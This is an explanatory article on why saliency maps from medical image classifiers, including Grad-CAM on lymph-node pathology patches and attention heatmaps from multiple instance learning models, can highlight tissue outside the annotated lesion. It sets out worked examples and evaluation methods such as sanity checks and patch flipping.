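# Off-target saliency maps in medical image classifiers: what it means when the highlighted tissue is not the annotated lesion

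## Slides, annotations and heatmaps

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an overlay on an image that scores each region for its supposed contribution to a classifier's output. In medicine, the classifier takes a tissue slide, chest radiograph or mammogram and returns a label such as "tumour" or "normal". Developers show the map beside the label so that a doctor can check whether the label is based on the disease. When the map is overlaid with an expert's outline of the lesion, the map's highest-scoring region often lies outside the outline.

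Accurate classifiers can also produce off-target maps. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found that maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method that draws on a network's late layers, located findings at a hit rate of at most 0.575, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested mammography classifiers and counted a hit whenever the map's peak came within 5 mm of the cancer. Grad-CAM peaks still missed 42% of the lesions in non-dense breasts and 56% in dense ones. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026), a network trained to distinguish three kinds of tumour on brain MRI was right in about 94% of images, yet the peak of the map fell inside the tumour in only 27%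 of them. For pituitary tumours, the accuracy was 95% and the hit rate was 7%.

Either that network relies largely on parts of the image outside the tumour, or the map is a poor guide to what the network relies on, or both are partly true. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know which, and nobody could tell from accuracy and overlap alone.

### From glass slide to patch

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease from thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and its images are too large for an ordinary classifier to process at once. A laboratory stains each slice, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. A scanner then photographs the slide at roughly a quarter of a micrometre per pixel, producing a whole-slide image of around 10 gigapixels. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) give this size in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel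 lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, which describes CAMELYON, their public collection of slides from five Dutch medical centres.

Lymph nodes are small filters in the lymphatic system, and the node that drains a breast tumour first is the most likely to hold cells that have spread from it. The presence and size of these deposits help decide the patient's stage and treatment. Much of the research on detecting them automatically uses the Dutch slides. Of the 73 studies in the review *Computational methods for metastasis detection in lymph nodes*, 26 used CAMELYON16, the first part of the collection.

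*Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology* (Song, Jaume and colleagues, 2024) describes how digital slides are usually prepared for a neural network. Each slide's image file holds the same tissue at several magnifications, typically from ×40 (about 0.25 micrometres per pixel) down to ×5 (about 2 micrometres per pixel). Software removes the empty background and cuts the tissue into small square patches, which the network processes separately. Patches at ×20 or ×40 show the shape of individual nuclei but little of their surroundings, while patches at ×5 show how the tissue is arranged but lose the fine detail.

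*NRK-ABMIL*, a method for finding small metastases in the CAMELYON slides, uses patches of 224 × 224 pixels at ×20. At half a micrometre per pixel, each patch is about 0.11 mm wide, and a 10-gigapixel slide would yield some 50,000 patches if tissue covered all of it. Metastases range from single cells to deposits more than 2 mm across, so the tumour on a slide may occupy one corner of a single patch or fill several hundred patches.

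### Feature maps, class scores and labels

These classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters, each a grid of learned weights, across the patch. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern is present and low where it is absent. Later layers apply new filters to these maps, which lets them respond to more complicated patterns, and the grid shrinks. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet design. Its 50-layer version, ResNet-50, turns a 224 × 224 image into 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 positions each. Each position corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the patch.

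The network then averages each feature map over its 49 positions and adds up the averages, each with its own weight:

$$S_{\text{tumour}} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_k \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $w_k$ is the weight learned for this map and the class "tumour", and $b$ is a constant. The sum $S_{\text{tumour}}$ is the class score. The softmax then converts the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to one. Averaging discards position, so the patch's single tumour score does not show which of the 49 positions it came from. A saliency method has to reconstruct that information afterwards.

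To learn the weights, the network needs examples with labels, either for single patches (small squares of the slide) or for whole slides. In CAMELYON, the slide label gives the size category of the largest metastasis, or "none". Patch labels take a lot of work because a pathologist has to mark regions by hand. The easier alternative is to copy the slide's label onto every patch, which works tolerably when tumour fills most of the slide. Song and colleagues point out that this works badly for lymph nodes, because when a slide contains one small metastasis, copying its label mislabels thousands of healthy patches as tumour. Many groups therefore use multiple instance learning (MIL), which trains on slide labels by pooling the features of many unlabelled patches.

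Neither kind of label indicates where in a patch the tumour lies. A network that predicted the labels correctly from something in the patch other than the tumour cells would do just as well in training.

### The outline and the map

An annotation is the outline, box or point an expert uses to mark a lesion. For CAMELYON16, a laboratory technician and a doctoral student traced the metastases, and one of two breast pathologists checked each outline. Staining a neighbouring section of the same tissue for the protein cytokeratin made the tumour cells much easier to pick out. Across the collection, 209 slides have detailed outlines.

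Such an outline shows where the people who drew it judged the tumour cells to be, but not everything a pathologist looks at to reach a diagnosis. It can also be incomplete. Some of the slides hold two consecutive sections of the same node, and the annotators outlined tumour in only one of them because outlining the other would not have changed the slide's label. Litjens and colleagues also list 15 slides that may contain unlabelled metastatic areas.

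Anyone who presents a saliency map is claiming that the highlighted regions did more than the others to produce the model's score. Unlike an annotator's outline, this is a claim about the model rather than the tissue, and it can be false. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review for the computational pathology group of the medical imaging society MICCAI, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) stress that a saliency map is an output of the explanation method, not of the model. They add that different methods routinely highlight different regions of the same slide.

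A map is off-target when its strongest region, or most of its total score, lies outside the expert's annotation. These two criteria can give different results, for instance when a map has a sharp peak just outside the outline but most of its total score inside it. Some authors use the term more loosely. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) applies it to heat outside the liver, which compares the map with an organ instead of a lesion. The example is a scan without metastases, so there is no lesion to compare the map with.

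### One patch, four readings

Suppose a ResNet-50 with two classes, tumour and normal, gives a high tumour score to a lymph-node patch of 224 × 224 pixels at ×20. Its Grad-CAM map has the same 7 × 7 grid as the network's last feature maps, so each grid cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. That is about 16 micrometres across, enough for one or two biological cells. A pathologist's outline of a metastasis covers 10 of the 49 grid cells, about a fifth of the patch. The map peaks outside the outline, in a grid cell of unannotated tissue. These dimensions match networks and slides in everyday use.

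There are four ways to read the mismatch.

- The map misreports the model: the tissue under the peak contributed little to the tumour score, and the saliency method put the peak in the wrong place.
- The annotation is incomplete: there is tumour under the peak, and the annotators left it out.
- The model uses real signs of disease outside the lesion, such as a change in the surrounding tissue that tends to accompany a metastasis.
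- The model uses a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease, such as a pen mark or one hospital's staining.

These explanations have different implications for the classifier. If the map is at fault, the classifier may still be sound. If the annotation omits tumour that the classifier found, the overlap score will count a correct detection as an error. A classifier that responds to real changes around the lesion may be using evidence that the outline was never meant to capture, but one that relies on a pen mark may fail at another hospital.

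More than one of these readings can be true at once. The annotators may have missed a small cluster of tumour cells in a patch whose map is also inaccurate. Or the model may rely partly on the metastasis and partly on the tint of the stain. The tint covers the whole patch, so no peak could represent it properly, but a 7 × 7 map will nearly always have one. The brain MRI images that Akter and colleagues used also contain mixed evidence. Earlier research had shown that a classifier can predict the tumour type in these images from information outside the tumour, including the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. A network trained on them could use both that information and the tumour itself.

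### Faithfulness and plausibility

Two properties of a map underlie the four readings, and they are easy to confuse, although a map can have one without the other. Faithfulness is how closely the map reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how closely it matches what an expert would point to.

Innani and colleagues make nearly the same distinction with their own terms, "causal validity" and "causability." An explanation has causal validity if the highlighted region influences the prediction, which one can test by covering or altering the region, running the model again, and seeing whether the score changes. It has causability if it gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding of the output, which only people who know the disease can judge. The review lists causal validity separately from technical fidelity, and "faithfulness" can refer to either. The review's basic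 check for both, however, is whether removing the highlighted region worsens the prediction.

A saliency map can have clinical meaning without causal validity. For example, a map that highlights cribriform glands, a sieve-like growth pattern that pathologists associate with aggressive prostate cancer, would look right to a pathologist. But if covering the glands doesn't change the prediction, the model is using something else and the map is misleading. A map can also have causal validity without clinical meaning, as when a survival model's prediction depends on slide edges or tissue folds and the map highlights them.

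A saliency map that highlights an implausible region can be more useful than a plausible one if it reflects what the model relies on. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the method, describes a network trained on photographs from an image search engine to distinguish doctors from nurses. The network reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, keeping the total the same, accuracy rose to 90%. This improvement suggests that the maps were roughly right about what the model had been using, even though hair is not a sensible way to identify a doctor.

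A plausible map with no such backing is harder to catch, since readers have no obvious reason to check it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes how a map can highlight the lesion even though changing the highlighted region may barely change the prediction. Akter and colleagues show that a map's overlap with the tumour can improve while its faithfulness stays about the same. They trained a second version of their brain-tumour network with an added objective that rewards maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of saliency peaks inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. On three tests of faithfulness, which remove or restore image regions in order of saliency, one result improved, one worsened and one stayed the same. These results come from a single dataset and a single random seed, so the exact figures deserve little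 weight, but anyone who had looked only at overlap with the tumour would have reported better explanations.

Overlap with an outline is only a proxy for plausibility. In the lymph-node patch, a pathologist might recognise the tissue under the peak as a reaction to the nearby metastasis and find the map entirely reasonable, even though it is off-target by the definition above.

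## How Grad-CAM builds a map, and how it can mark tissue the model did not use

When a Grad-CAM map peaks outside the pathologist's outline, as in the lymph-node patch, the tissue under the peak may have done little to raise the tumour score. How likely this is depends on how Grad-CAM calculates the value of each grid cell and on the kind of network it is applied to.

### From class score to coloured overlay

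Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, starts once the network has classified a patch. By then, the ResNet-50 in the example has produced 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 positions and a tumour score $S$. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the score with respect to every value in the feature maps, $\partial S/\partial A^k_{ij}$. This is the rate at which the score would change as the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ increased, with the other values held fixed. One backward pass computes all 100,352 gradients.

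Grad-CAM then averages the 49 gradients of each feature map into a single weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that the pattern this feature map detects tends to push the tumour score up. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results position by position, and replaces negative sums with zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{2048}\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

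Finally, the software rescales the 49 values so that the largest becomes 1, enlarges the grid to 224 × 224 pixels by interpolation, and lays it over the patch in colour, usually with red for the highest values.

### How averaging can move the peak

The averaging step gives a pattern the same weight wherever it appears in the patch. In some networks, though, the layers after the feature maps can give a pattern a large weight in one place and none in another. Draelos and Carin (2020) pointed out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM can highlight places that had no effect on the score in such networks.

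A very small network is enough to see the problem. Suppose it has one feature map of 2 × 2 positions, followed by a linear layer that multiplies each position by its own weight and adds up the four products. In a linear layer, the gradients are simply the weights. Let the feature map and the gradients be

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

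The score is 2 × 4 = 8, and all of it comes from the lower right cell. The upper left cell has the highest activation, but its weight is zero, so erasing that cell would leave the score at 8.

Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to (0 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1 and multiplies the whole feature map by 1, which leaves it unchanged. The map therefore peaks in the upper left cell and has half that value in the lower right. If a pathologist had outlined a lesion in the lower right cell, the map would count as off-target even though the model had used only the lesion.

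Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_{k}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, this gives

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}$$

which puts the whole score where it came from. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM, applied to the last convolutional layer, gives each position's exact contribution to the score in any convolutional network that ends in a single linear layer. They offer no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers at the end, where neither method has one.

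They also compared the two methods on everyday photographs, using two networks that end in one linear layer without pooling. Grad-CAM's maps deviated from the true contributions for all 20 classes of object, but they overlapped the objects slightly better than HiResCAM's did. On one network, the mean intersection over union (the area that map and object share, divided by the area they cover together) was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. In 18 of the 20 classes, crowd workers comparing pairs of maps more often chose Grad-CAM's as the one focused on the object. So the averaging error can also move heat onto the object, making the model appear to rely on the object more than it does.

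In medical images, Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong organ even when the model used the right one. Draelos and Carin show two chest CT examples in which a network predicted a lung abnormality. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps would have had good reason to distrust the model, although two chosen examples don't show how often this happens.

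Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured the error in a network whose score could not be affected by the bottom 24% of the image. They started with VGG16, an older design whose fully connected layers take each position of the feature maps as a separate input, and permanently cut the connections from the lower rows. The network still learned to classify photographs reasonably well, with the right answer among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% without the cut.

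The researchers then made 200 test images with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. They divided the map's strength (its Euclidean norm) inside the strip by its strength over the whole image and multiplied by 100. An even map would score about 49. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on one half of the images and 21.6 on the other, while HiResCAM scored zero on both. Six other methods related to Grad-CAM also highlighted the strip, and the highest-scoring of them, EigenCAM, scored above an even map.

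This can happen even in an untrained network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the half of the image they disconnected from the score.

### Networks in which averaging does no harm

The ResNet-50 in the lymph-node example doesn't have this fault. Because it averages each feature map before the linear layer, a pattern counts the same wherever it occurs, and the gradient is

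$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{49}$$

at every position. Averaging 49 identical numbers loses nothing. The weight $\alpha_k$ is also $w_k/49$, and before the removal of negative values, the Grad-CAM map is

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{k} w_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} G_{ij} = S - b$$

The 49 cells add up to the class score minus its constant, so each cell is that position's share of the score. HiResCAM gives the same map. So does class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, apart from a constant factor. CAM uses the learned weights directly:

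$$C_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

Its values are 49 times as large, and the difference disappears when the software rescales the map.

If such a network averages the four positions of the 2 × 2 feature map and multiplies the result by 4, the score is 4 × 1.5 = 6, and every gradient is 1. Grad-CAM again returns the feature map, with 4 in the upper left and 2 in the lower right, but this time those values are correct, because the upper left cell supplied two thirds of the score.

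Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as designs of this kind. But developers often modify the last layers. *Explainable convolutional neural networks for assessing head and neck cancer histopathology* describes a tumour classifier with an extra layer of 1,024 units between the pooling and the output. Pooling still gives every position of a feature map the same gradient, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still produce the same map. If the extra layer is nonlinear, however, the map's cells may no longer add up to the score, and the map is only a local approximation of what each position contributed.

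The network's final layers are therefore worth checking before attributing an off-target map to the averaging step. A tissue classifier may have little use for position-specific weights because a patch has no natural top or bottom, unlike a chest scan, where the heart is always in roughly the same place.

### What lies under a grid cell

Even an exact account of the last layer describes its 49 positions, not the tissue beneath them.

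The Grad-CAM grid is coarse. In the head and neck study, each tile was 199.1 micrometres wide and its map had 7 × 7 values, so each value covered a square about 28 micrometres across. The researchers enlarged the maps to 224 × 224 pixels before laying them over the tissue. Enlarging a map makes it look smooth and detailed, but the contours between grid squares come from interpolation. In the lymph-node patch, each grid square is 16 micrometres wide. A decisive nucleus in the corner of a square would be about 11 micrometres from the centre, where the enlarged map normally peaks. Near the edge of a lesion, this distance alone could put the peak on the wrong side of the outline.

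One could apply Grad-CAM to an earlier layer with a finer grid. But the network combines that layer's features in further layers, so the score is no longer a simple sum over positions, and the guarantee for the last layer doesn't apply.

A second problem is the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a given position. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so this area grows from layer to layer. By the last layer of a ResNet-50, it covers the whole 224-pixel patch, although pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually have the most influence. A grid cell just outside the metastasis may have a high value because its filters responded to nearby tumour nuclei. The map then highlights the tissue beneath that cell, even though the nearby nuclei caused the cell to raise the tumour score.

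The network with the blind strip illustrates how large the effect can be. HiResCAM left the lower 61% of the image blank because the classifier did not use the last-layer positions there. But only the bottom 24% of the pixels had no influence on the score. The 37% in between affected the score through filters centred higher up, even though the map left them blank.

For the same reason, a peak one cell away from the outline is weaker evidence that the model is behaving oddly than a peak at the opposite end of the patch. An occlusion test, which covers the tissue under the peak and runs the network again, checks more directly whether the model used that tissue.

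### Rescaling, lost evidence and normal tissue

Rescaling sets the highest cell in a Grad-CAM map to 1 whether the network's evidence of tumour is very strong or almost absent, so a map whose largest raw value is 0.02 can look just like one whose largest raw value is 20. The only exception is a map with no positive values, which stays blank.

Graziani, Lompech and colleagues avoided this in *Evaluation and Comparison of CNN Visual Explanations for Histopathology* by putting all their test images on a common scale. They trained a network to find tumour in patches from CAMELYON and from PanNuke, a collection of tissue images with outlines of individual nuclei. The CAM maps averaged 4.03 for tumour patches the network recognised, 1.83 for those it missed and 1.53 for normal patches it classified correctly. Rescaling each image separately would have hidden most of that difference and given the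 normal patches bright red spots too.

Grad-CAM also hides evidence against a class, because it replaces negative values in the map with zero. Suppose the positive cells in a ResNet's tumour map add up to 3 and the negative cells add up to −5. Together they lower the tumour score by 2, but the finished map shows only the positive cells, so a reader would not see the stronger evidence against tumour.

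A related problem arises in networks that compute separate scores for "tumour" and "normal", as the one in the example does. With two classes, only the difference between the scores affects the probabilities, so tissue that raises both scores equally can be highlighted in the tumour map without affecting the prediction. A cell that adds 2 to both scores is highlighted more strongly than a cell that adds 1 to the tumour score and subtracts 1 from the normal score, even though only the second cell affects the prediction. Applying Grad-CAM to the difference between the two scores would fix this.

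Maps for the prediction "normal" are even harder to interpret. The absence of a tumour is a property of the whole patch, so there is no particular spot where the map should peak. In the head and neck study, the researchers couldn't tell why the network would favour the regions Grad-CAM highlighted in correctly classified non-tumour tiles. In the breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the class-specific methods all highlighted the lesion in the example of a malignant tumour, although Grad-CAM's heat was more spread out. In the example without a lesion, the maps varied much more from method to method.

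Graziani and colleagues found that the explanation methods they compared agreed best on patches the network classified as normal. This seems to be the opposite result, but most of the agreement was between maps whose values the common scale had kept low everywhere.

### Transformers

All of this concerns convolutional networks, but pathology has been moving from them to transformers. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of colorectal and other cancers, describes this shift as rapid and says that methods for explaining transformers have lagged behind.

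A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and represents each by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, self-attention lets each token draw information from all the others. The original design adds a "class token" that belongs to no part of the image and collects information for the final score. Researchers apply Grad-CAM by arranging the image tokens back into a grid and treating each of their components as a feature map. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), for instance, does this in the last transformer block of a network for endoscopy images.

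Grad-CAM fits vision transformers poorly. If only the class token feeds the score, the image tokens leaving the last block don't affect it and their gradients are zero, so Grad-CAM has to use the tokens from before the last attention layer. Each of those tokens may already carry information from anywhere in the image. A highlighted grid cell therefore shows that its token mattered, but the evidence may have come from the other side of the image.

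*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks, most of them transformers, using natural images. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not carry over reliably to transformers. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ had the best localisation scores on most of the transformers when the target was a box around the object, but scoring against exact object outlines showed that much of this advantage arose because the box test had become too easy. On transformers in which every token can attend to every other, the two methods' maps were also sensitive to small changes in the image. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, produced more stable maps but located objects badly. These results come from photographs and may not hold for tissue, but they give no reason to assume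 that Grad-CAM's performance on ResNets carries over to a pathology transformer.

### Does the map depend on the model at all?

A map can be wrong in a more basic way if it depends on the image and hardly at all on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise its training images. If the maps stay the same in either test, they can't explain what the network learned.

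Grad-CAM's maps changed, so Adebayo and colleagues counted it as passing. Guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels while discarding negative gradients, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two kinds of map together, also failed. Guided backpropagation's maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces contours without using a network. That would be a particular danger in histology, where tracing the edges of nuclei produces a convincing picture whatever the network has learned.

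Grad-CAM passed the test, but this result depends somewhat on how similarity is measured. Under the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from methods that failed.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, repeated the randomisation on a pneumonia classifier for chest radiographs. Grad-CAM was again the most sensitive to it. Plain gradient maps, which had passed the 2018 test, barely got worse at locating the pneumonia when the researchers randomised the weights. Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice and found that the two sets of maps differed considerably for every method. The comparison can't show whether the two copies had learned different things or the maps were unstable,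 but a hospital that retrains its classifier should expect the heatmaps to change.

Researchers disagree about what it proves when a method fails the randomization test. Many test images contain one prominent object, and a method that highlights that object will give similar maps for a trained network and a random one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation also passed, because its maps followed the object that determined the label. The paper agrees that a map that does not depend on the model is useless for explaining it, but argues that the original images were a poor test of which methods have that defect.

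Passing the test is weak evidence that a map shows what the model used. The test detects maps that don't depend on the model's weights, but a map can depend on every weight and still highlight the wrong region. Grad-CAM, for example, passes the test but highlights a strip of the image that can't affect the score.

### Tests on tissue

Graziani and colleagues ran the randomisation test and several others on their tumour network, an Inception V3 that classified 80% of the test patches correctly. They explained its predictions with CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LIME. LIME divides the image into irregular segments, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output.

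The methods often disagreed about which parts of a patch mattered. CAM and Grad-CAM gave similar maps, with an average SSIM of 0.8, as expected from such closely related methods. For most other pairs, agreement fell as the predicted probability of tumour rose, so the maps tended to diverge in the patches where a pathologist would most want to know what the network had detected.

Small changes in the number of segments or random combinations also changed LIME's maps, unless there were more than 100 segments and more than 1,000 combinations. But when the researchers changed only the random seed, the maps were consistent only with about 10 segments, so no setting made LIME stable in both tests. The three CAM methods don't have these settings, so this instability doesn't apply to them.

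All three CAM methods passed the randomisation test. But in 100 patches with outlined tumour nuclei, the trained network's maps overlapped with the nuclei no better than the maps of a network with entirely random weights. Graziani and colleagues concluded that the apparent focus on tumour nuclei was no evidence of what the network had learned, and that such maps should not be used to prove that its decisions are sound.

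I would not read this as proof that the maps were meaningless.

The researchers set a low threshold for counting pixels as highlighted. On average, 60% of the pixels in tumour patches passed it, so even a random map would cover many nuclei. A threshold that low could miss a real difference in where the maps peak. A network can also use features other than nuclei, and the outlines left out some of these, such as dividing cells.

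The head and neck study was more favourable to Grad-CAM, but its test was less demanding. The researchers examined samples of correct predictions and found that Grad-CAM concentrated on tumour cells. Its maps also tended to agree with those from HR-CAM, a method that combines several layers and is unrelated to HiResCAM. For the tumour classifier, the most common correlation between the two was 0.70. But both methods draw on the same feature maps, so they can share the same mistakes, and the researchers did not check whether altering the highlighted cells changed the predictions.

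*Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification* (2025) did make that kind of check, on patches of colorectal tissue. It removed and then restored regions in the order of their Grad-CAM values, and recorded how fast the score fell and recovered. It did this to compare ways of training a classifier, and reports that its own training method produced more faithful maps. The averages come from only 10 patches, and comparing training methods doesn't establish whether Grad-CAM ranks the regions better than another method would, or better than a random ranking.

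## Heatmaps of whole slides and the limits of attention weights

Grad-CAM explains one patch at a time, but pathologists often see a heatmap of the whole slide, with one colour per patch. The colours usually come from a multiple instance learning (MIL) model, and most commonly show its attention weights, which set each patch's share when the model combines the patches. Such a map can peak outside the outlined tumour because a patch can get a high weight whether it raised or lowered the tumour score.

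### From patches to a slide score

A MIL model has three parts. The patch encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, its features. Developers now often use a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of slides, as the encoder and leave its weights unchanged. An aggregation model then merges the features of all the patches into one list for the slide, and a final layer computes the score from that list.

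A popular way to merge the patches is attention pooling, which Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, set out step by step. A small network computes an attention score $a_m$ from the features $h_m$ of patch $m$. The softmax turns these scores into weights that are positive and add up to one:

$$\tilde a_m=\frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

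The slide's features $z$ are the weighted average of the patches' features. In the simplest case, a linear layer with weights $w$ and constant $b$ then gives the class score:

$$z=\sum_m \tilde a_m h_m,\qquad S=w\cdot z+b$$

To make a heatmap, software colours each patch by its weight $\tilde a_m$ and returns it to its position on the slide. As with Grad-CAM, rescaling the colours can exaggerate small differences. Hashimoto and colleagues, for example, use a sigmoid to confine $a_m$ to values between 0 and 1 before applying the softmax. No patch can then have more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another, yet a rescaled map would still run from blue to red.

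### How the most attended patch can lower the score

Because the weights add up to one, the slide's score is itself a weighted average:

$$S=\sum_m \tilde a_m v_m,\qquad v_m=w\cdot h_m+b$$

Here $v_m$ is the score the slide would get if patch $m$ were its only patch. It can be positive or negative, and the attention map does not show it.

For a slide with three patches and $b = 0$, the tumour score is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.

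| Patch | Attention weight | Score of the patch alone | Weight × score | Slide score without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Patch A has twice the attention weight of patch B, so it would be the red spot on the heatmap, but removing A would raise the tumour score from 1 to 4. If A is normal tissue and B is the metastasis, the attention map is off-target even though nearly all the model's evidence of tumour came from B.

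The last column follows from the way the remaining weights grow to add up to one again when a patch is removed. The general formula is

$$S-S_{\text{without }m}=\frac{\tilde a_m}{1-\tilde a_m}\,(v_m-S)$$

A larger weight makes the effect of removing a patch larger, but the direction of the effect depends on whether the patch's own score is above or below the slide's. Patch C's score equals the slide's, so removing it does not change the slide's score.

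Attention weights also don't show which class a patch supports. A model with separate scores for tumour and normal usually computes both from the same pooled features, so the attention map is the same for both classes. Some designs learn separate weights for each class, but those weights are still positive, and a patch with a high "tumour" weight can still lower the tumour score.

Training rewards only the correct slide label, so it doesn't push attention weights towards being good explanations. In *ReaMIL* (2026), Jung, Choi and Kim call the weights a side effect of training. Highly attended patches can be redundant, and they may not be enough for the prediction on their own.

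In newer aggregation models, the weights are even harder to interpret because the patches exchange information. Grad-CAM has the same problem with vision transformers. A common map for transformers is attention rollout, which averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix and multiplies the results together. Mamba models exchange information between patches in a sequence layer and then apply attention pooling.

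### Testing a map by removing patches

*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) used patch flipping, a procedure that needs no annotations, to test how much this matters in practice.

The procedure ranks a slide's patches by their heatmap values and divides them into 100 equal groups. It removes the highest-ranked group, runs the aggregation model and final layer on the remaining patches, records the output, and repeats this until no patches are left, when the model gets an array of zeros. Then it starts again from the full slide and removes the lowest-ranked patches first. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly in the first run and stay high for much of the second.

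Let $f(X_i)$ be the output after the removal of $i$ groups. The area under each curve is

$$\text{AUPC}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=0}^{100} f(X_i)$$

and the final measure, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), is the area between the two curves:

$$\text{SRG}=\text{AUPC}_{\text{lowest first}}-\text{AUPC}_{\text{highest first}}$$

A random map has an expected SRG of zero, since its two orders are interchangeable.

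In the three-patch example, each patch can be its own group, so the divisor is 3 instead of 100. Removing the most attended patches first gives scores of 1, 4, 1 and 0, and removing the least attended first gives 1, 1, −1 and 0. The attention map's SRG is therefore (1 − 6)/3, or about −1.7, which is worse than random. When the patches are ranked by their own scores (B, C, A), removing the highest-ranked first gives 1, −0.7, −1 and 0, and removing the lowest-ranked first gives 1, 4, 5 and 0, for an SRG of about 3.6.

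Occlusion tests on ordinary images have to fill the covered region with something, and the network may react to the filling. MIL models accept any number of patches, so Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that patch flipping avoids this problem. But a slide reduced to its most suspicious 1% of patches may still be unlike anything in the training data. The test also uses only the map's ranking of the patches, so a map could pass it and still greatly exaggerate the difference between two regions.

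### Six methods in sixty settings

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues compared six ways of scoring patches:

- Attention uses the pooling weights or, for transformers, attention rollout.
- "Single" gives the model one patch at a time and takes the output as that patch's score.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed, so that the total stays the same.
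- Integrated gradients (IG) scales all the features up from zero to their actual values, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies them by the features.
- Gradient × input multiplies the features by the gradient at their actual values only.
- Squared gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each patch and discard the sign.

Gradient × input is the same kind of product that HiResCAM uses, but HiResCAM's guarantee depended on a single linear layer after the feature maps. Attention pooling isn't linear, because a patch's features also determine its weight.

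The researchers applied the methods to three aggregation models (attention pooling, a transformer and a Mamba model), each with two patch encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2, on ten prediction tasks. Four were classification tasks: finding metastases in CAMELYON16, telling two types of lung cancer apart, and predicting a viral infection or a gene mutation from the tissue. Two were regression tasks, predicting the activity of a gene and a score for defective DNA repair in breast cancer. Four were survival prediction tasks for cancers of the breast, kidney, brain and bowel. The researchers ran patch flipping on every test slide in each of the 60 resulting settings.

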